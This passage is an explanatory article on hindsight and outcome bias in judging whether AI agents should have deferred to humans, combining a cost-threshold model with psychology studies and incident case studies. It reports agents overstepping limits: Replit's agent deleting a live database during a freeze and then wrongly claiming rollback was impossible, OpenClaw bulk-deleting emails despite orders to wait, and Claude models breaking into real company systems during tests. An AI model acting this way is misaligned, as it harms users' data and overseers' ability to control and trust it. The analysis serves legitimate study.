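# Hindsight bias in judging whether an AI agent should have deferred

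## What it means to say an AI agent should have deferred

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task by acting on its own. It runs commands, edits files, sends messages or spends money, then reads the results and chooses the next step. When an action does damage, reviewers tend to ask whether the agent should have stopped to check with a human first, and they already know the outcome, which the agent could not see when it acted. Their answer shapes the agent's instructions and permissions, and so how often the next agent interrupts someone. Few experiments have tested reviews of this kind, and much of the relevant evidence comes from medicine and law, where people have been judging each other's decisions after the fact for far longer.

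Suppose a company tells a coding agent to free up disk space. The agent writes a script that deletes old test databases, which it identifies by name. The names look right, but there is a small chance that one of the databases is live and holds customer records. The agent can run the script, or show it to an engineer and wait for an answer. Deferral, which engineers also call escalation, means stopping before an action and handing the decision to a human, as the agent would by asking "May I run this?" The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes this from clarification, in which the agent keeps control and seeks only information, for example by asking "Which server did you mean?"

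Suppose the agent runs the script and one of the databases turns out to be live. In a post-incident review, someone reads the transcript, the stored record of the agent's inputs, written reasoning, actions and results, to work out what went wrong. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, say a reviewer needs activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools the agent used. They trace incidents to design and training, to the circumstances of the task, and to flaws in the agent's observation, understanding, decision-making and execution. A failure to defer will often appear as a flaw in decision-making, although something earlier may have caused it. They add that public incident databases usually lack the agent's written reasoning, because developers regard it as sensitive and reporting is voluntary. Outsiders therefore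 tend to judge these cases from screenshots and press reports.

The reviewer of the clean-up script knows that the database was live, and this knowledge can distort the verdict in two ways. The first is hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an outcome was after learning it. The reviewer might look at the list of names and estimate a one-in-ten chance of hitting live data, when a colleague who didn't know the outcome would have estimated one in two hundred. The second is outcome bias, the tendency to rate the same decision as better or worse because of how it turned out. A reviewer with this bias may accept the one-in-two-hundred estimate and still call the decision bad because the database turned out to be live.

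So hindsight bias distorts the estimated probability and outcome bias distorts the rating of the decision. They often come together, but they need not, and a remedy for one can leave the other untouched. If the file contains a risk estimate that somebody wrote down before the run, the reviewer can hardly inflate the probability any more. Nothing stops the same reviewer from marking the decision down anyway. (Experiments with anaesthetists and mock jurors have measured effects of this sort.)

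Outcome bias can also make an agent's bad decision look good. *Evaluating AI Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Helzner, 2026) gives the example of an insurance system that routes a claim to ordinary handling or escalates it to a specialist. The system may reasonably route a claim that looks routine to ordinary handling, only for the claim to deteriorate for reasons nobody could have anticipated. It may also mishandle a claim that then settles without trouble. If the insurer labels each decision by how the claim turned out, it will mark the first decision wrong and the second right because of luck.

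The alternative is to judge the decision ex ante, on the information available when the agent made it. A missed deferral is then one where the agent acted although, on what was known at the time, it should have asked, and a needless deferral is one where it asked although asking was more trouble than it could be expected to prevent. Developers treat both as faults. Anthropic, in its constitution for its Claude models, lists checking in more than necessary on simple agentic tasks among the things that make the model "more annoying and less useful", and also warns against actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm. To tell a missed deferral from a needless one, a reviewer needs a threshold for when the agent should ask.

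### The deferral threshold

Whether an agent should have deferred depends, to a first approximation, on four quantities. Let p be the probability that the action does harm, L the loss if it does, and c the burden of asking, including the human's time and the delay. Let q be the catch rate, the probability that a human who is asked will stop an action that would have done harm.

If the agent acts without asking, the expected cost is pL. If it asks, it pays c for certain, and the harm still gets past the human with probability 1 − q, so the expected cost is c + p(1 − q)L. Asking is cheaper when

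c + p(1 − q)L < pL, that is, when p·q·L > c.

The left side of the last inequality is the harm that asking can be expected to prevent. Solving for p gives the deferral threshold, the probability of harm above which the agent should defer:

p* = c/(qL).

For the clean-up script, say that restoring a live database costs $10,000, that interrupting an engineer costs $50, and that the engineer would spot the problem four times out of five. Then p* = 50/(0.8 × 10,000) = 0.625%, or one in 160. An agent facing a risk of 0.5% should run the script without asking. The following are the expected costs over 1,000 such runs, at several levels of risk:

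| Probability of harm per run | Never asking | Always asking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | $10,000 | $52,000 |
| 0.5% | $50,000 | $60,000 |
| 0.625% | $62,500 | $62,500 |
| 2% | $200,000 | $90,000 |

In the 0.5% row, never asking leads to five wrecked databases on average, at $10,000 each. Always asking costs $50,000 in interruptions and fails to prevent one of the five accidents, which adds another $10,000. So the company is better off by about $10,000 if the agent never asks, even though more databases are wrecked.

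Now suppose the company reviews the files from its five accidents. In each case, a $50 question would have had an 80% chance of preventing a $10,000 loss. The five questions would have cost $250 and saved about $40,000, so it is hard to read those files without concluding that the agent should have asked. But at the moment of decision the agent could not tell which of the 1,000 runs it was in, and asking the same question in the other 995 would have cost $49,750 and prevented nothing. A review of the accident files alone will tend to find five missed deferrals where, by assumption, there were none.

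This happens even if the reviewer has no psychological bias and merely forgets how the files were selected. Hindsight bias makes it worse. In this example, even a small bias, such as remembering the risk as 0.7% instead of 0.5%, puts the estimate over the threshold.

A reviewer should still take the accident into account. As Helzner puts it, the outcome is evidence, although it is not identical to the quality of the decision. Suppose that nine in ten naming schemes are tidy and one in ten is sloppy, and that a script of this type does harm once in 1,000 runs under a tidy scheme and once in 20 under a sloppy one. An agent that cannot tell which scheme it is dealing with faces an overall risk of 0.59%, just under the threshold, and should go ahead. If an accident follows, Bayes' rule raises the probability that this company's scheme is sloppy from 10% to about 85%, and the risk of the next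 run rises above 4%. The agent should then ask every time from now on, but it was still right to go ahead with the first run, because the risk given what it knew then was below the threshold. A company can therefore tighten its rule after an accident without finding fault in the decision that led to it. Reviewers who confuse these two findings will blame agents for not knowing something that was learned only from the accident.

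### Chow's rule, and what the threshold assumes

The idea of weighing the harm of an error against the harm of handing a case over predates language models. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) describes the optimum rule for a pattern-recognition system that may reject an input when it is too unsure to classify it. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule for two classes: if rejecting is c times as bad as an error, the system should answer only when the probability of one of the classes exceeds 1 − c. With c = 0.2, it answers at any probability above 80%, whether 88% or 96%, and rejects the input otherwise.

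A reviewer only needs to know whether the risk the agent faced was above or below the threshold, not its exact size. This is often easy, because the risk was plainly one in 10,000 or one in ten. Near the threshold, it is close to impossible. Telling a true rate of 0.5% from a threshold of 0.625% would take something like ten thousand comparable runs, which no post-incident review has. A reviewer can therefore be confident that the agent should have deferred only when the risk was well above the threshold.

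Chow's rule assumes that rejected cases go to an expert who always predicts correctly, which *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) identifies as a special case of deferral. In the notation above, q = 1 and the threshold becomes c/L. Later work dropped this assumption. In "learning to defer", a problem that *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) credits to Madras and colleagues, a system learns when to pass a case to an expert who also makes mistakes. Consulting the expert is then worthwhile only if it reduces the expected loss by more than the fee (*A Query Is Not a Commitment*, 2026). *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) concludes that, in practice, a system should defer when it is uncertain about something the expert handles better, because uncertainty alone is a poor reason to defer. For example, an agent that is unsure about a script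 gains little by asking an engineer who cannot read it.

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) applies the rule to language-model agents. Assuming a perfect human, the agent escalates when its probability of error exceeds c/L, the ratio of the loss from asking to the loss from an error. In the clean-up script example this threshold is 0.5%, so an agent facing a 0.5% risk would be indifferent. Acting is the better choice in that example only because the engineer misses one time in five.

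These rules are simple because they assume a lot. The threshold in the last section assumes that somebody knows p, that L can be quantified, and that the human's only effect is to stop harmful actions. Each assumption fails in ways that matter for a review.

The assumption about the human is the easiest to underrate. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh 2026) also derives a threshold from a loss L, an escalation cost c and a reliability q, for an agent that hands its task to a stronger model. But there q is the probability that the stronger model answers correctly, whether or not the first agent would have, so the stronger model can spoil a task that the first agent would have got right. When the agent has finished its work and must either answer or escalate, it should escalate if its own probability of success is below q − c/L. With the same $50, $10,000 and 0.8, it should escalate only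 when its probability of failure exceeds 20.5%, more than thirty times the threshold for the clean-up script. Human approvers probably fall between these two cases. They mostly stop or allow an action, but they also block harmless ones and occasionally change a sound plan into a bad one. A reviewer who brings up the engineer's reliability should say which kind of reliability they mean.

Nor is q a constant. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, there is a warning that multiple confirmations for trivial actions could habituate users to approving everything. If that is right, each needless deferral lowers the catch rate a little for the deferrals that count. At q = 0.2 the threshold for the clean-up script rises from 0.625% to 2.5%, so an agent whose approvers have stopped reading should, oddly enough, ask less often. (It would be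 better to get the approvers reading again. Measured catch rates exist for some approval systems, and they vary a good deal.)

Agents are poor judges of p. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju had eight language models predict recorded human decisions, such as whether a hotel guest would cancel or a lender would approve a loan, and then choose between acting on the prediction and escalating it. They inferred each model's confidence in its predictions from how often it escalated. Models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition, and one small model, Qwen3.5-9B, overestimated its accuracy by as much as 41 percentage points. The accuracy at which models switched from mostly escalating to mostly acting also varied. It was about 53% for GPT-5-mini and about 91% for GPT-5-nano, which is from the same family. These were forecasting tasks with error rates above 20%, which differ from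 decisions such as whether to delete a database, and none of the eight models is among the strongest of late 2026. But an error of even a few percentage points would be several times a threshold of 0.625%. A risk estimate in an agent's written reasoning is therefore a record of what the model wrote and doesn't establish what the risk was.

Reviewers also have to decide whether "known at the time" includes what the agent could easily have found out. The agent in the example could perhaps have run one more command to see when each database last received data. If it skipped a check that was quick and obviously relevant, a reviewer can fault it for that without relying on the accident. But after an accident, the check that would have caught the problem always looks obvious. Before the run it may have been one of forty possible checks, and in that case the reviewer should ask whether all forty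 were worth doing.

The loss L is also hard to set, but for a different reason. The cost of restoring a database is roughly known, but there is no agreed dollar value for leaked medical records or a broken promise to a customer. A reviewer can always make a deferral look mandatory by raising L enough. Since p* is inversely proportional to L, valuing the loss at $100,000 instead of $10,000 lowers the threshold to 0.0625%, which changes the verdict on the agent from "right to proceed" to "should have asked." L, too, must therefore be the value a sensible person would have set beforehand.

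Finally, an agent usually has more options than asking and acting. For irreversible steps, OpenAI suggests options such as backing up the current state first or doing a dry run. If a backup cuts the loss from $10,000 to $500, the threshold rises to 12.5%, and the agent loses most of its reason to ask. In many real cases, the better criticism may be that the agent neither asked nor made a backup. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* also cites work on sequential decisions in which irreversible early errors make it more valuable to defer in time.

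### Explicit limits and judgements of risk

Sometimes nobody has to estimate p because a human has already decided the matter, for example by telling the agent, "Do not touch production this week." An agent can therefore have reason to defer either because a human has set an explicit limit or because the agent itself judges that the risk is too high.

OpenAI's specification separates limits on what the assistant may do from judgements of risk. The assistant must work within an agreed scope, which defines what it may do and when it must pause for approval, and "no exceptions apply", even where stepping outside seems to be in the user's interest. Inside that scope, it must use judgement and keep side effects small, especially irreversible ones. In one worked example, a user asks the assistant to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete old promotional emails. No limit forbids the deletion,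 since the user explicitly asked for it, but the specification still counts it as a violation to start deleting in bulk without showing the user what will be deleted. The approved answer offers to show a list and to archive the messages instead, so that the user can recover them. People could reasonably disagree with this judgement of risk.

Two well-known incidents are of the other sort. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was trying out Replit's coding agent. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies during what was supposed to be a "code and action freeze". The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) adds that Lemkin had told the agent not to change any code without permission. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad,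 confirmed that the agent had deleted production data and called this unacceptable.

The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, but it wasn't, and Lemkin recovered the data. Within days, the harm had shrunk from the loss of months of work to a disrupted weekend. A reviewer judging risk would be tempted to be more lenient after learning this. It should make no difference here, because the agent ran a destructive command during a freeze. A reviewer can establish that from the part of the transcript that ends with the command, before anyone knows what the command did.

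A reviewer should not use the transcript after that point as a record of what led to the deletion. In its later messages, the agent described a "catastrophic error of judgement" and, according to Fortune, said it had panicked in response to empty queries. It wrote these messages when the loss was already known and an angry user was asking about it, and it was also wrong about the rollback.

In the second incident, in February 2026, an agent called OpenClaw began deleting emails in bulk from the inbox of Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta. Willison (2026) reproduces her posts about it. She had told the agent to suggest what it would archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to". She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01 pm, "Stop don't do anything" a minute later and "STOP OPENCLAW" a minute after that, but the commands kept running. She had to run to the computer hosting the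 agent to stop it.

Accounts differ on the damage. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that hundreds of emails were gone, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) reports that the agent attempted to delete them. A reviewer doesn't need to resolve this difference, because even if the agent had deleted nothing, it would still have acted where Yue had told it to wait.

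The verdict is less clear if "the agent" means only the language model. According to Yue, her inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which an agent's software condenses a long history to fit the model's working memory, and her instruction was lost in the process. The model may therefore no longer have had the instruction when it made the first deletion. But Yue gave her instruction to the whole system, including its memory, and the whole system broke it. Whether the fault lies with the model or the software around it matters for fixing the problem, but not for whether the system should have deferred.

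A limit can also be vague. In *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, Huang (2026) compares these two cases and argues that users authorise tasks while agents decide on single operations, and that operations which are each plausible can add up to something no one authorised. A reviewer then will not find one step that broke a rule and has to go back to asking what the agent could have foreseen. This is a fair description of many long agent runs, but it fits the Replit and OpenClaw deletions less well, because a freeze on all actions and an order to wait both rule out a deletion under any reading.

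Even when a limit was explicit, knowing the outcome can affect how severely people judge the breach. The outcome also largely determines which breaches people notice, since an agent that ignores a freeze to fix a typo will rarely make the news. But people can conclude that the agent should have deferred without estimating p. Judgements of risk have no explicit limit to rely on, and hindsight can change the verdict most in those cases.

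The OpenClaw case also contains one of those, and it was Yue's. She had run the agent on a small test inbox for weeks without trouble before using it on her real one. The columnist Ahmed (2026), *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, and other sources repeat her own description of that decision as a "rookie mistake". It may have been one, since a larger inbox is a different test and someone in her job might have thought of that. But she called it that after the emails had started to disappear, and several weeks of clean runs are about as much evidence as most people collect before they trust a tool.

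## Anaesthetists and mock jurors who knew how the case ended

Nobody can know whether Yue would have called her decision a rookie mistake if the emails had stayed where they were. Experimenters avoid this problem by writing a case with two endings and showing each ending to a different group. The rest of the case is the same, so a difference between the groups' verdicts must come from the ending.

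The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff began this line of work in 1975. Scientific American's *The perils of hindsight judgment* describes how his participants read 150-word accounts of historical or clinical events, followed by four possible outcomes. Some also learned which outcome had occurred. Fischhoff asked this group to guess the probabilities that people who didn't know the outcome would give. Their guesses for the actual outcome were higher than the probabilities those people gave, according to Baron and Hershey's *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988).

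That finding is about probabilities, but a review of an agent decides whether it should have taken a precaution. The closest experiment to such a review is about a bridge.

### The flood in Duluth

In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) gave 76 Stanford undergraduates a fictional problem facing the city of Duluth. The city has built a drawbridge over a river that carries no traffic in winter. It can leave the bridge unstaffed in those months, or pay an operator $100,000 a year to watch the weather and raise the bridge if the river threatens to flood. A flood would do about $1 million of damage.

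Twenty-five of the students heard the case as a planning hearing, with the decision still open. The other 51 heard it as a civil trial. In their version the city had decided to go without the operator, and in the first winter a barge broke loose, lodged under the bridge among chunks of ice and caused a flood that damaged a bakery. Both versions were half-hour tapes with slides. The same actors played six witnesses, who appeared in the same order and gave almost the same testimony.

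Both groups also received the same decision rule, from a 1947 opinion by the American judge Learned Hand. Under this rule, a defendant is careless if the burden of a precaution is less than the probability of the injury multiplied by its size. With the figures above, the students were to favour the operator, or hold the city liable, only if the yearly probability of a preventable flood was over 10%. The trial group was explicitly told to judge that probability on the information available when the city made its decision.

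This is equivalent to the deferral threshold. The operator's pay corresponds to c, the burden of asking. The case assumes that an operator would certainly prevent the flood, so q = 1 and p* = 100,000/1,000,000, or 10%. A city that leaves its bridge unstaffed and an agent that runs a script without asking both avoid a certain, modest burden and accept a small chance of a large loss. In most years the operator would have nothing to do, just as the answer to most of an agent's questions would be "yes, go ahead".

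At the hearing, 6 of the 25 students (24%) wanted to hire the operator. At the trial, 29 of the 51 (57%) held the city liable for not having hired one, the same choice that three quarters of the hearing group had made. The judge warned half of the trial group about hindsight, but this made almost no difference.

Probability estimates differed much less between the hearing and the trial than verdicts did. Kamin and Rachlinski report average estimates separately for each verdict, and weighting these by the number of students gives an overall average of about 9% at the hearing and 13% at the trial, on either side of the 10% threshold. Among students who reached the same verdict, the estimates hardly differed. Those who favoured the precaution put the risk at about 16% before the flood and 18% after it, and those who opposed it put the risk at about 7% in both cases. Some students may have chosen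 the verdict first and then picked a number to match. If so, the number was partly a justification, and the experiment can't show whether the flood changed what students thought the city could have foreseen or simply made them want to blame it. The same doubt applies to an incident report that puts an agent's risk just above the threshold.

The testimony suggests, though not conclusively, that the hearing group was right, although Kamin and Rachlinski concede that people may underestimate a disaster that hasn't happened yet. A meteorologist said that the river had reached dangerous levels in five of the past 60 years (8.3%) and had never risen as high as the new bridge. A flood also required something to block the river. One dock inspector had seen no boats break loose in ten winters, while a retired colleague remembered four or five cases in 40 years. If a blockage is only dangerous when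 the water is high, the risk was below 8.3% and the city was right to save its money. But nobody had records of how a new bridge at that spot would catch ice, so a juror could defend a somewhat higher figure.

Raising the estimate from 9% to 13% can also be sensible. A flood in the bridge's first winter is evidence about the river. Someone whose earlier estimate of 9% rested on the equivalent of about 23 years of records should raise it to roughly 13% after one more year that includes a flood. That would be a fair forecast for the next winter, but it doesn't answer the judge's question.

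It is uncertain how far this result carries over to agents. The sample was small, and although the observed gap was 33 percentage points, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 11 to 54. The participants were students who did not deliberate together and received no instruction on the burden of proof. A trial may also invite blame in a way that a planning hearing doesn't, but so does a post-incident review. The most important difference is probably that reviewers of agents seldom get a formula with the costs already filled in. They must estimate both the loss L and the probability, and knowing the outcome could distort both estimates.

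Agents' thresholds also tend to be far below 10%. If hindsight raised every estimate by the same proportion as in Duluth, a 0.5% risk would cross the threshold for the clean-up script, but a 0.1% risk would rise only to 0.14%, still well under it. Nobody has shown that the bias works proportionally at such low probabilities, where people's estimates are poor anyway. Still, a modest bias should cause wrong judgments mostly in cases that were already close to the threshold.

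### Doctors' decisions with two endings

Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, asked 112 practising anaesthetists to review 21 cases in which something had gone wrong. The researchers wrote a second version of each case, identical except that a temporary injury became permanent, or the reverse. The anaesthetists, who did not know the purpose of the study, rated the care as appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible to judge, using their own sense of prudent practice.

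The share of "appropriate" ratings fell by 31 percentage points when a temporary injury was changed to a permanent one, and rose by 28 when a permanent injury was changed to a temporary one. Ratings were significantly harsher for the more severe outcome in 15 of the 21 pairs. Except for the twin cases, the study's setup is close to how a company reviews an agent, with a competent person reading a file and applying an unwritten professional standard. But it is hard to say exactly what the anaesthetists got wrong, because a reader might take a permanent injury as a hint that the team reacted slowly, or that the patient had shown signs of trouble that the file left out.

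Baron and Hershey closed that gap by stating the risk. In their first experiment, 20 students rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician decides to operate on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the stated risk was the same in both versions.

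Twenty students is a very small sample, and each of them saw both endings. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the heart case with 692 people online, each of whom saw only one ending. They had published their hypotheses and planned analyses beforehand. The physician's decision scored 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure, a difference of 1.1 standard deviations. When the patient made the decision, the scores were 1.76 and 0.90, a difference of 0.77 standard deviations. Both effects are large, but the average after a failure was still above zero, so participants on the whole judged the decision less clearly right rather than wrong.

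Baron and Hershey asked eight of their students whether the outcome ought to count. Seven said no, yet their ratings depended on it. In the study by Aiyer and colleagues, only 44 participants said the outcome should be left out, and the average answer was above 4 on a five-point scale of whether to take it into account. Participants answered after rating the decision, so some may have been defending the ratings they had just given. If most of them meant it, telling reviewers that outcome bias is an error will do little, because many won't agree. Even the 44 who said the outcome should be left out rated the decision 0.64 standard deviations higher after a success.

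Two of Baron and Hershey's less famous results are more relevant to deferral. In their third experiment, 40 students judged people who chose between gambles, such as a certain $200 against an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, they rated taking the gamble 7.5 if it won and −6.5 if it lost. The students knew that a fair roulette wheel determined the result, so losing was not evidence of a bad choice. They also rated taking the $200 higher if the gamble would have lost (15.1) than if it would have won (9.3).

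An agent that asks first is taking the safe option. Its question looks fussy if the engineer approves the script and it runs without trouble, but wise if the engineer finds a live database on the list. Since most scripts are harmless, outcome bias could make many reasonable questions look like needless deferrals. In accident reviews, the bias has the opposite effect and makes reasonable actions look like missed deferrals. Learning what the other option would have led to had about half the effect of learning the actual result (5 points against 10), and few companies hold a review because an agent asked a question it could have skipped. But users who find an agent annoying may be informally reviewing such questions many times a day.

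The other result concerns a pointless test. A woman has a 5% chance of cancer, and she and her physician have agreed to treat it at once only if the probability reaches 20%. An X-ray would detect 80% of cancers but would also give a false alarm in 20% of healthy patients. A positive X-ray would raise her probability to only about 17%, which is not enough to change the treatment. This is like an agent asking a human who cannot stop anything (q = 0).

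The students still preferred ordering the X-ray. Ordering it scored 16.8 if she turned out to be healthy and 11.2 if she had cancer. Skipping it scored −1.0 if she was healthy and −9.3 if she had cancer. In a further experiment, skipping it scored about −11 whatever the outcome. So people seem to dislike a decision-maker who doesn't check, even when checking is useless and nothing bad has happened. A reviewer with the same preference would fault an agent for not asking an engineer who could not have spotted the problem, and hiding the outcome from that reviewer would not prevent this.

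In *Investigators are human too*, Lea, Budworth and colleagues (2025) surveyed 212 people about three hospital incidents, which involved a fall, an X-ray and a wrong dose. Each incident came with the findings of an investigation. Every participant read about one incident in which the patient suffered little or no harm, one in which the patient suffered severe harm and one in which the patient died.

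Ratings of how responsible the staff were rose only from 2.99 to 3.25 on a five-point scale between the mildest ending and death. Ratings of how avoidable the incident was stayed high, at about 4. Participants knew in all three versions that something had gone wrong, so the survey can show how a worse accident affects the ratings, but it can't show the effect of having an accident at all.

The remedies participants proposed depended more on the ending. After a death, 62 of the 212 participants chose at least one punitive recommendation, compared with 40 after little or no harm. Among the 41 patient-safety experts, 10 did so after a death and 6 after little or no harm. Participants also rated an investigation as more important when the patient had died (4.73 against 4.09). For agents, this tendency would add to the selection problem in the five accident files, since people will mostly open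 the files in which a missed deferral is easiest to see.

### How large the bias usually is

In two meta-analyses, the average effect of hindsight on judged probability was much smaller than the gap in the flood verdicts. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 95 studies and found an average difference of 0.39 standard deviations. This means about 65% of people who know the outcome give a higher estimate than the average person who doesn't. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17, which they called small. It converts to about 0.35 standard deviations, close to the 2004 figure.

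By the usual conversion, the flood verdicts differ by about 0.8 standard deviations, twice the average. The difference may be this large partly because the threshold lay between the two most popular estimates, 5% and 15%, so a student who moved from one to the other also changed verdict.

The effects also varied widely around the average. In both meta-analyses, "almanac" questions, which test general knowledge, produced unusually large effects. Guilbault and colleagues found smaller effects for real events and case histories, which are closer to an incident file. They also found smaller effects for good or bad outcomes than for neutral ones, which counts against the assumption that hindsight bias grows with the damage. Studies that tried to reduce the bias did not show smaller effects. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham add that the bias depends on how familiar people are with the task, so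 results from students may not generalize well to engineers who read agent transcripts every week.

Some attempts to repeat these findings have failed. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, closely replicated one of Fischhoff's experiments with 890 people and found the bias. But FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a public record of replications, lists two failures alongside that success. *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* describes a failure to reproduce an outcome bias in ratings of how ethical a decision was. Rubin quotes Blank and colleagues, who looked for hindsight bias in how expected research results seemed, found no support for their hypothesis, and concluded in 2026 that researchers had overestimated how general the bias is.

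The evidence is firmer for verdicts of negligence, which resemble a finding that an agent should have deferred. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* reports that in an overwhelming majority of studies, people found negligence more often when they knew of the harm. However, nearly all of those studies used students or people eligible for jury service, and the earlier evidence on professional judges was sparse and mixed. It is therefore reasonable to expect some distortion when people review an agent's decision to go ahead, but these experiments don't show how much to correct for it.

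### When the outcome is evidence

The main objection is that judging by results is often sensible. If a reviewer doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, a bad result is a reason to suspect a bad decision. Baron and Hershey agree. They distinguish information that only the decision-maker has, information that only the person judging has, and information that both share, and they accept the outcome as a clue to what the decision-maker privately knew. In a 1992 paper, Hershey and Baron examined when judging by outcomes is justified. According to *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, courts must often decide whether an outcome reveals anything about the quality of a decision, and they do so in a "scattershot fashion".

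Suppose there is no sign of trouble in nine out of ten runs of the clean-up script, and 1 in 500 of those runs does harm. In the remaining runs, the agent sees a warning, such as a listing that shows new data arriving in one of the "old" databases, but goes ahead anyway, and 1 in 20 of those runs does harm. If the agent should defer when the risk of harm is above 0.625%, it is right to go ahead when there is no warning, because the risk is 0.2%. Going ahead despite the warning is a missed deferral, because the risk is 5%.

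Now a reviewer learns only that a live database is gone. Out of 1,000 runs, the 900 without a warning lead to 1.8 accidents on average and the 100 with a warning lead to 5. The reviewer is right to be suspicious, because 74% of accidents (5 of 6.8) follow a missed deferral, while only 10% of all runs include one. An uneventful run, by contrast, lowers the probability of a missed deferral only from 10% to 9.6%.

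The argument gets weaker as the reviewer learns more about what the agent saw. The accident multiplies the odds of a missed deferral by 25, because harm is 25 times as likely with the warning (5% against 0.2%), but the resulting probability also depends on the odds beforehand. Suppose a reviewer who would notice 90% of warnings reads the transcript and finds none. The probability of a missed deferral is then about 1% before considering the accident and 22% after. For a more careful reviewer, who would notice 99% of warnings, the probability after the accident should be below 3%. If the reviewer has seen everything the agent saw, the accident is no longer evidence of a warning the reviewer missed, so it should not affect the verdict.

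A reviewer can get unusually close to seeing what an AI agent saw when it made a decision. An anaesthetist sees a patient's colour and hears the monitor, and little of that reaches the notes. A language model receives mostly text and images, which its operator can store in full. Caplan's reviewers therefore had a better excuse for using the outcome than a developer with a complete transcript has. Outsiders who must rely on press reports lack that record, so they can reasonably give an accident more weight.

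Complete transcripts aren't always available. After a compaction like the one in the OpenClaw case, a reviewer would need a record of what reached the model at each step. The reviewer may also misjudge how dangerous a visible sign was. An accident is fair evidence of that danger, but only when judging later runs.

Kneer and Skoczeń (2023), in *Outcome Effects, Moral Luck and the Hindsight Bias*, tested whether people's use of outcomes is a reasonable inference of this kind. In ten preregistered experiments with 2,043 participants, they compared responses to harmful and neutral endings. Participants who read of harm judged it to have been more probable, and so saw more negligence and assigned more blame. Using several tests, they conclude that the shift in judged probability is a systematic distortion.

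On this account, the error is that knowing the outcome makes people overestimate the risk. The later steps, calling someone negligent for taking a high risk and blaming them for negligence, are reasonable. A reliable risk estimate from before the run would then remove much of the excess blame. Some would remain, because people rated the heart operation and the roulette gambles by their results even when they knew the probability.

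### When people judge machines

All the decision-makers judged in these studies were human. Less is known about how outcomes affect judgements of machines, and the available experiments deal more with machines that give advice than with machines that act on their own.

In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021), 75 people tried to pick out pictures they had seen before. In each of 40 trials, a participant chose between two pictures, received a recommendation from an automated aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, made a final choice and learned whether it was correct. They then rated their trust in the aid. Wrong advice lowered trust more than right advice raised it. The drop was larger when the final answer was also wrong.

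Yang and colleagues interpret the first result as outcome bias. But the task had only two possible answers, so if the aid and the final answer were both wrong, the participant must have followed the aid. The extra loss of trust could come from the bad result or from having taken bad advice. Both also occur together when a human approves an agent's harmful plan. If the human blocks the plan, the proposal was just as bad, but these results suggest that the human will hold it against the agent less. An agent whose approvers catch its bad plans may therefore keep more trust than it deserves.

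When several AI systems are involved, people may also blame the wrong one. In Parakh and Feigh (2026), *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, 26 people played a naval strategy game with two AI advisers, one for attack and one for defence. Every minute, for up to seven minutes, they decided how to deploy five aircraft, and they saw the final score only at the end. Players changed their strategy more after bad games than after good ones. They often failed to identify which decisions had caused a failure and tended to blame one of the advisers, so their corrections had little to do with what had gone wrong.

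This resembles a long agent run in which the damage surfaces many steps after the decision that caused it. A reviewer may focus on the step nearest the damage, even though the agent should have asked much earlier. The comparison is limited because the players were commanders with 30 seconds for each decision, whereas a reviewer can take time to reread a transcript. Parakh and Feigh also used poorly trained advisers only in the easy games, so it is harder to separate the effect of bad advice from that of the game's difficulty.

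Hidalgo and colleagues compared judgements of humans and machines more directly in their 2021 book *How Humans Judge Machines*. They gave people the same scenarios with either a human or a machine acting, and concluded that people tend to judge humans by their intentions and machines by their results. The scenarios predate today's agents, which write out their reasons, and readers of a transcript may well treat those reasons as intentions. If they don't, they will give an agent less credit for having good grounds to run the script than they would give an engineer who made the same choice and lost the same database.

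## Anthropic's two assessments of the same Claude incidents

In July 2026 Anthropic gave three of its Claude models this kind of credit for their reasons after they broke into the systems of real companies during security tests. Two of the three had written that almost everything they touched was simulated, and Anthropic accepted those statements as an account of what the models believed. Six weeks later, in September, it concluded that it shouldn't have and withdrew much of the credit. Anthropic knew about the damage both times, so learning the outcome cannot explain the change. Its researchers had examined the transcripts differently the second time.

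The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to find secret information on a made-up company's machine. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the prompts described the setting as a simulation without internet access. But a misconfiguration gave the models internet access, and neither Anthropic nor the contractor that built the exercises noticed until July. No prompt stated which systems were in scope. Each model worked for between 10 and 34 hours with no human to answer questions, so deferring would have meant ending the exercise, or at least skipping a doubtful step.

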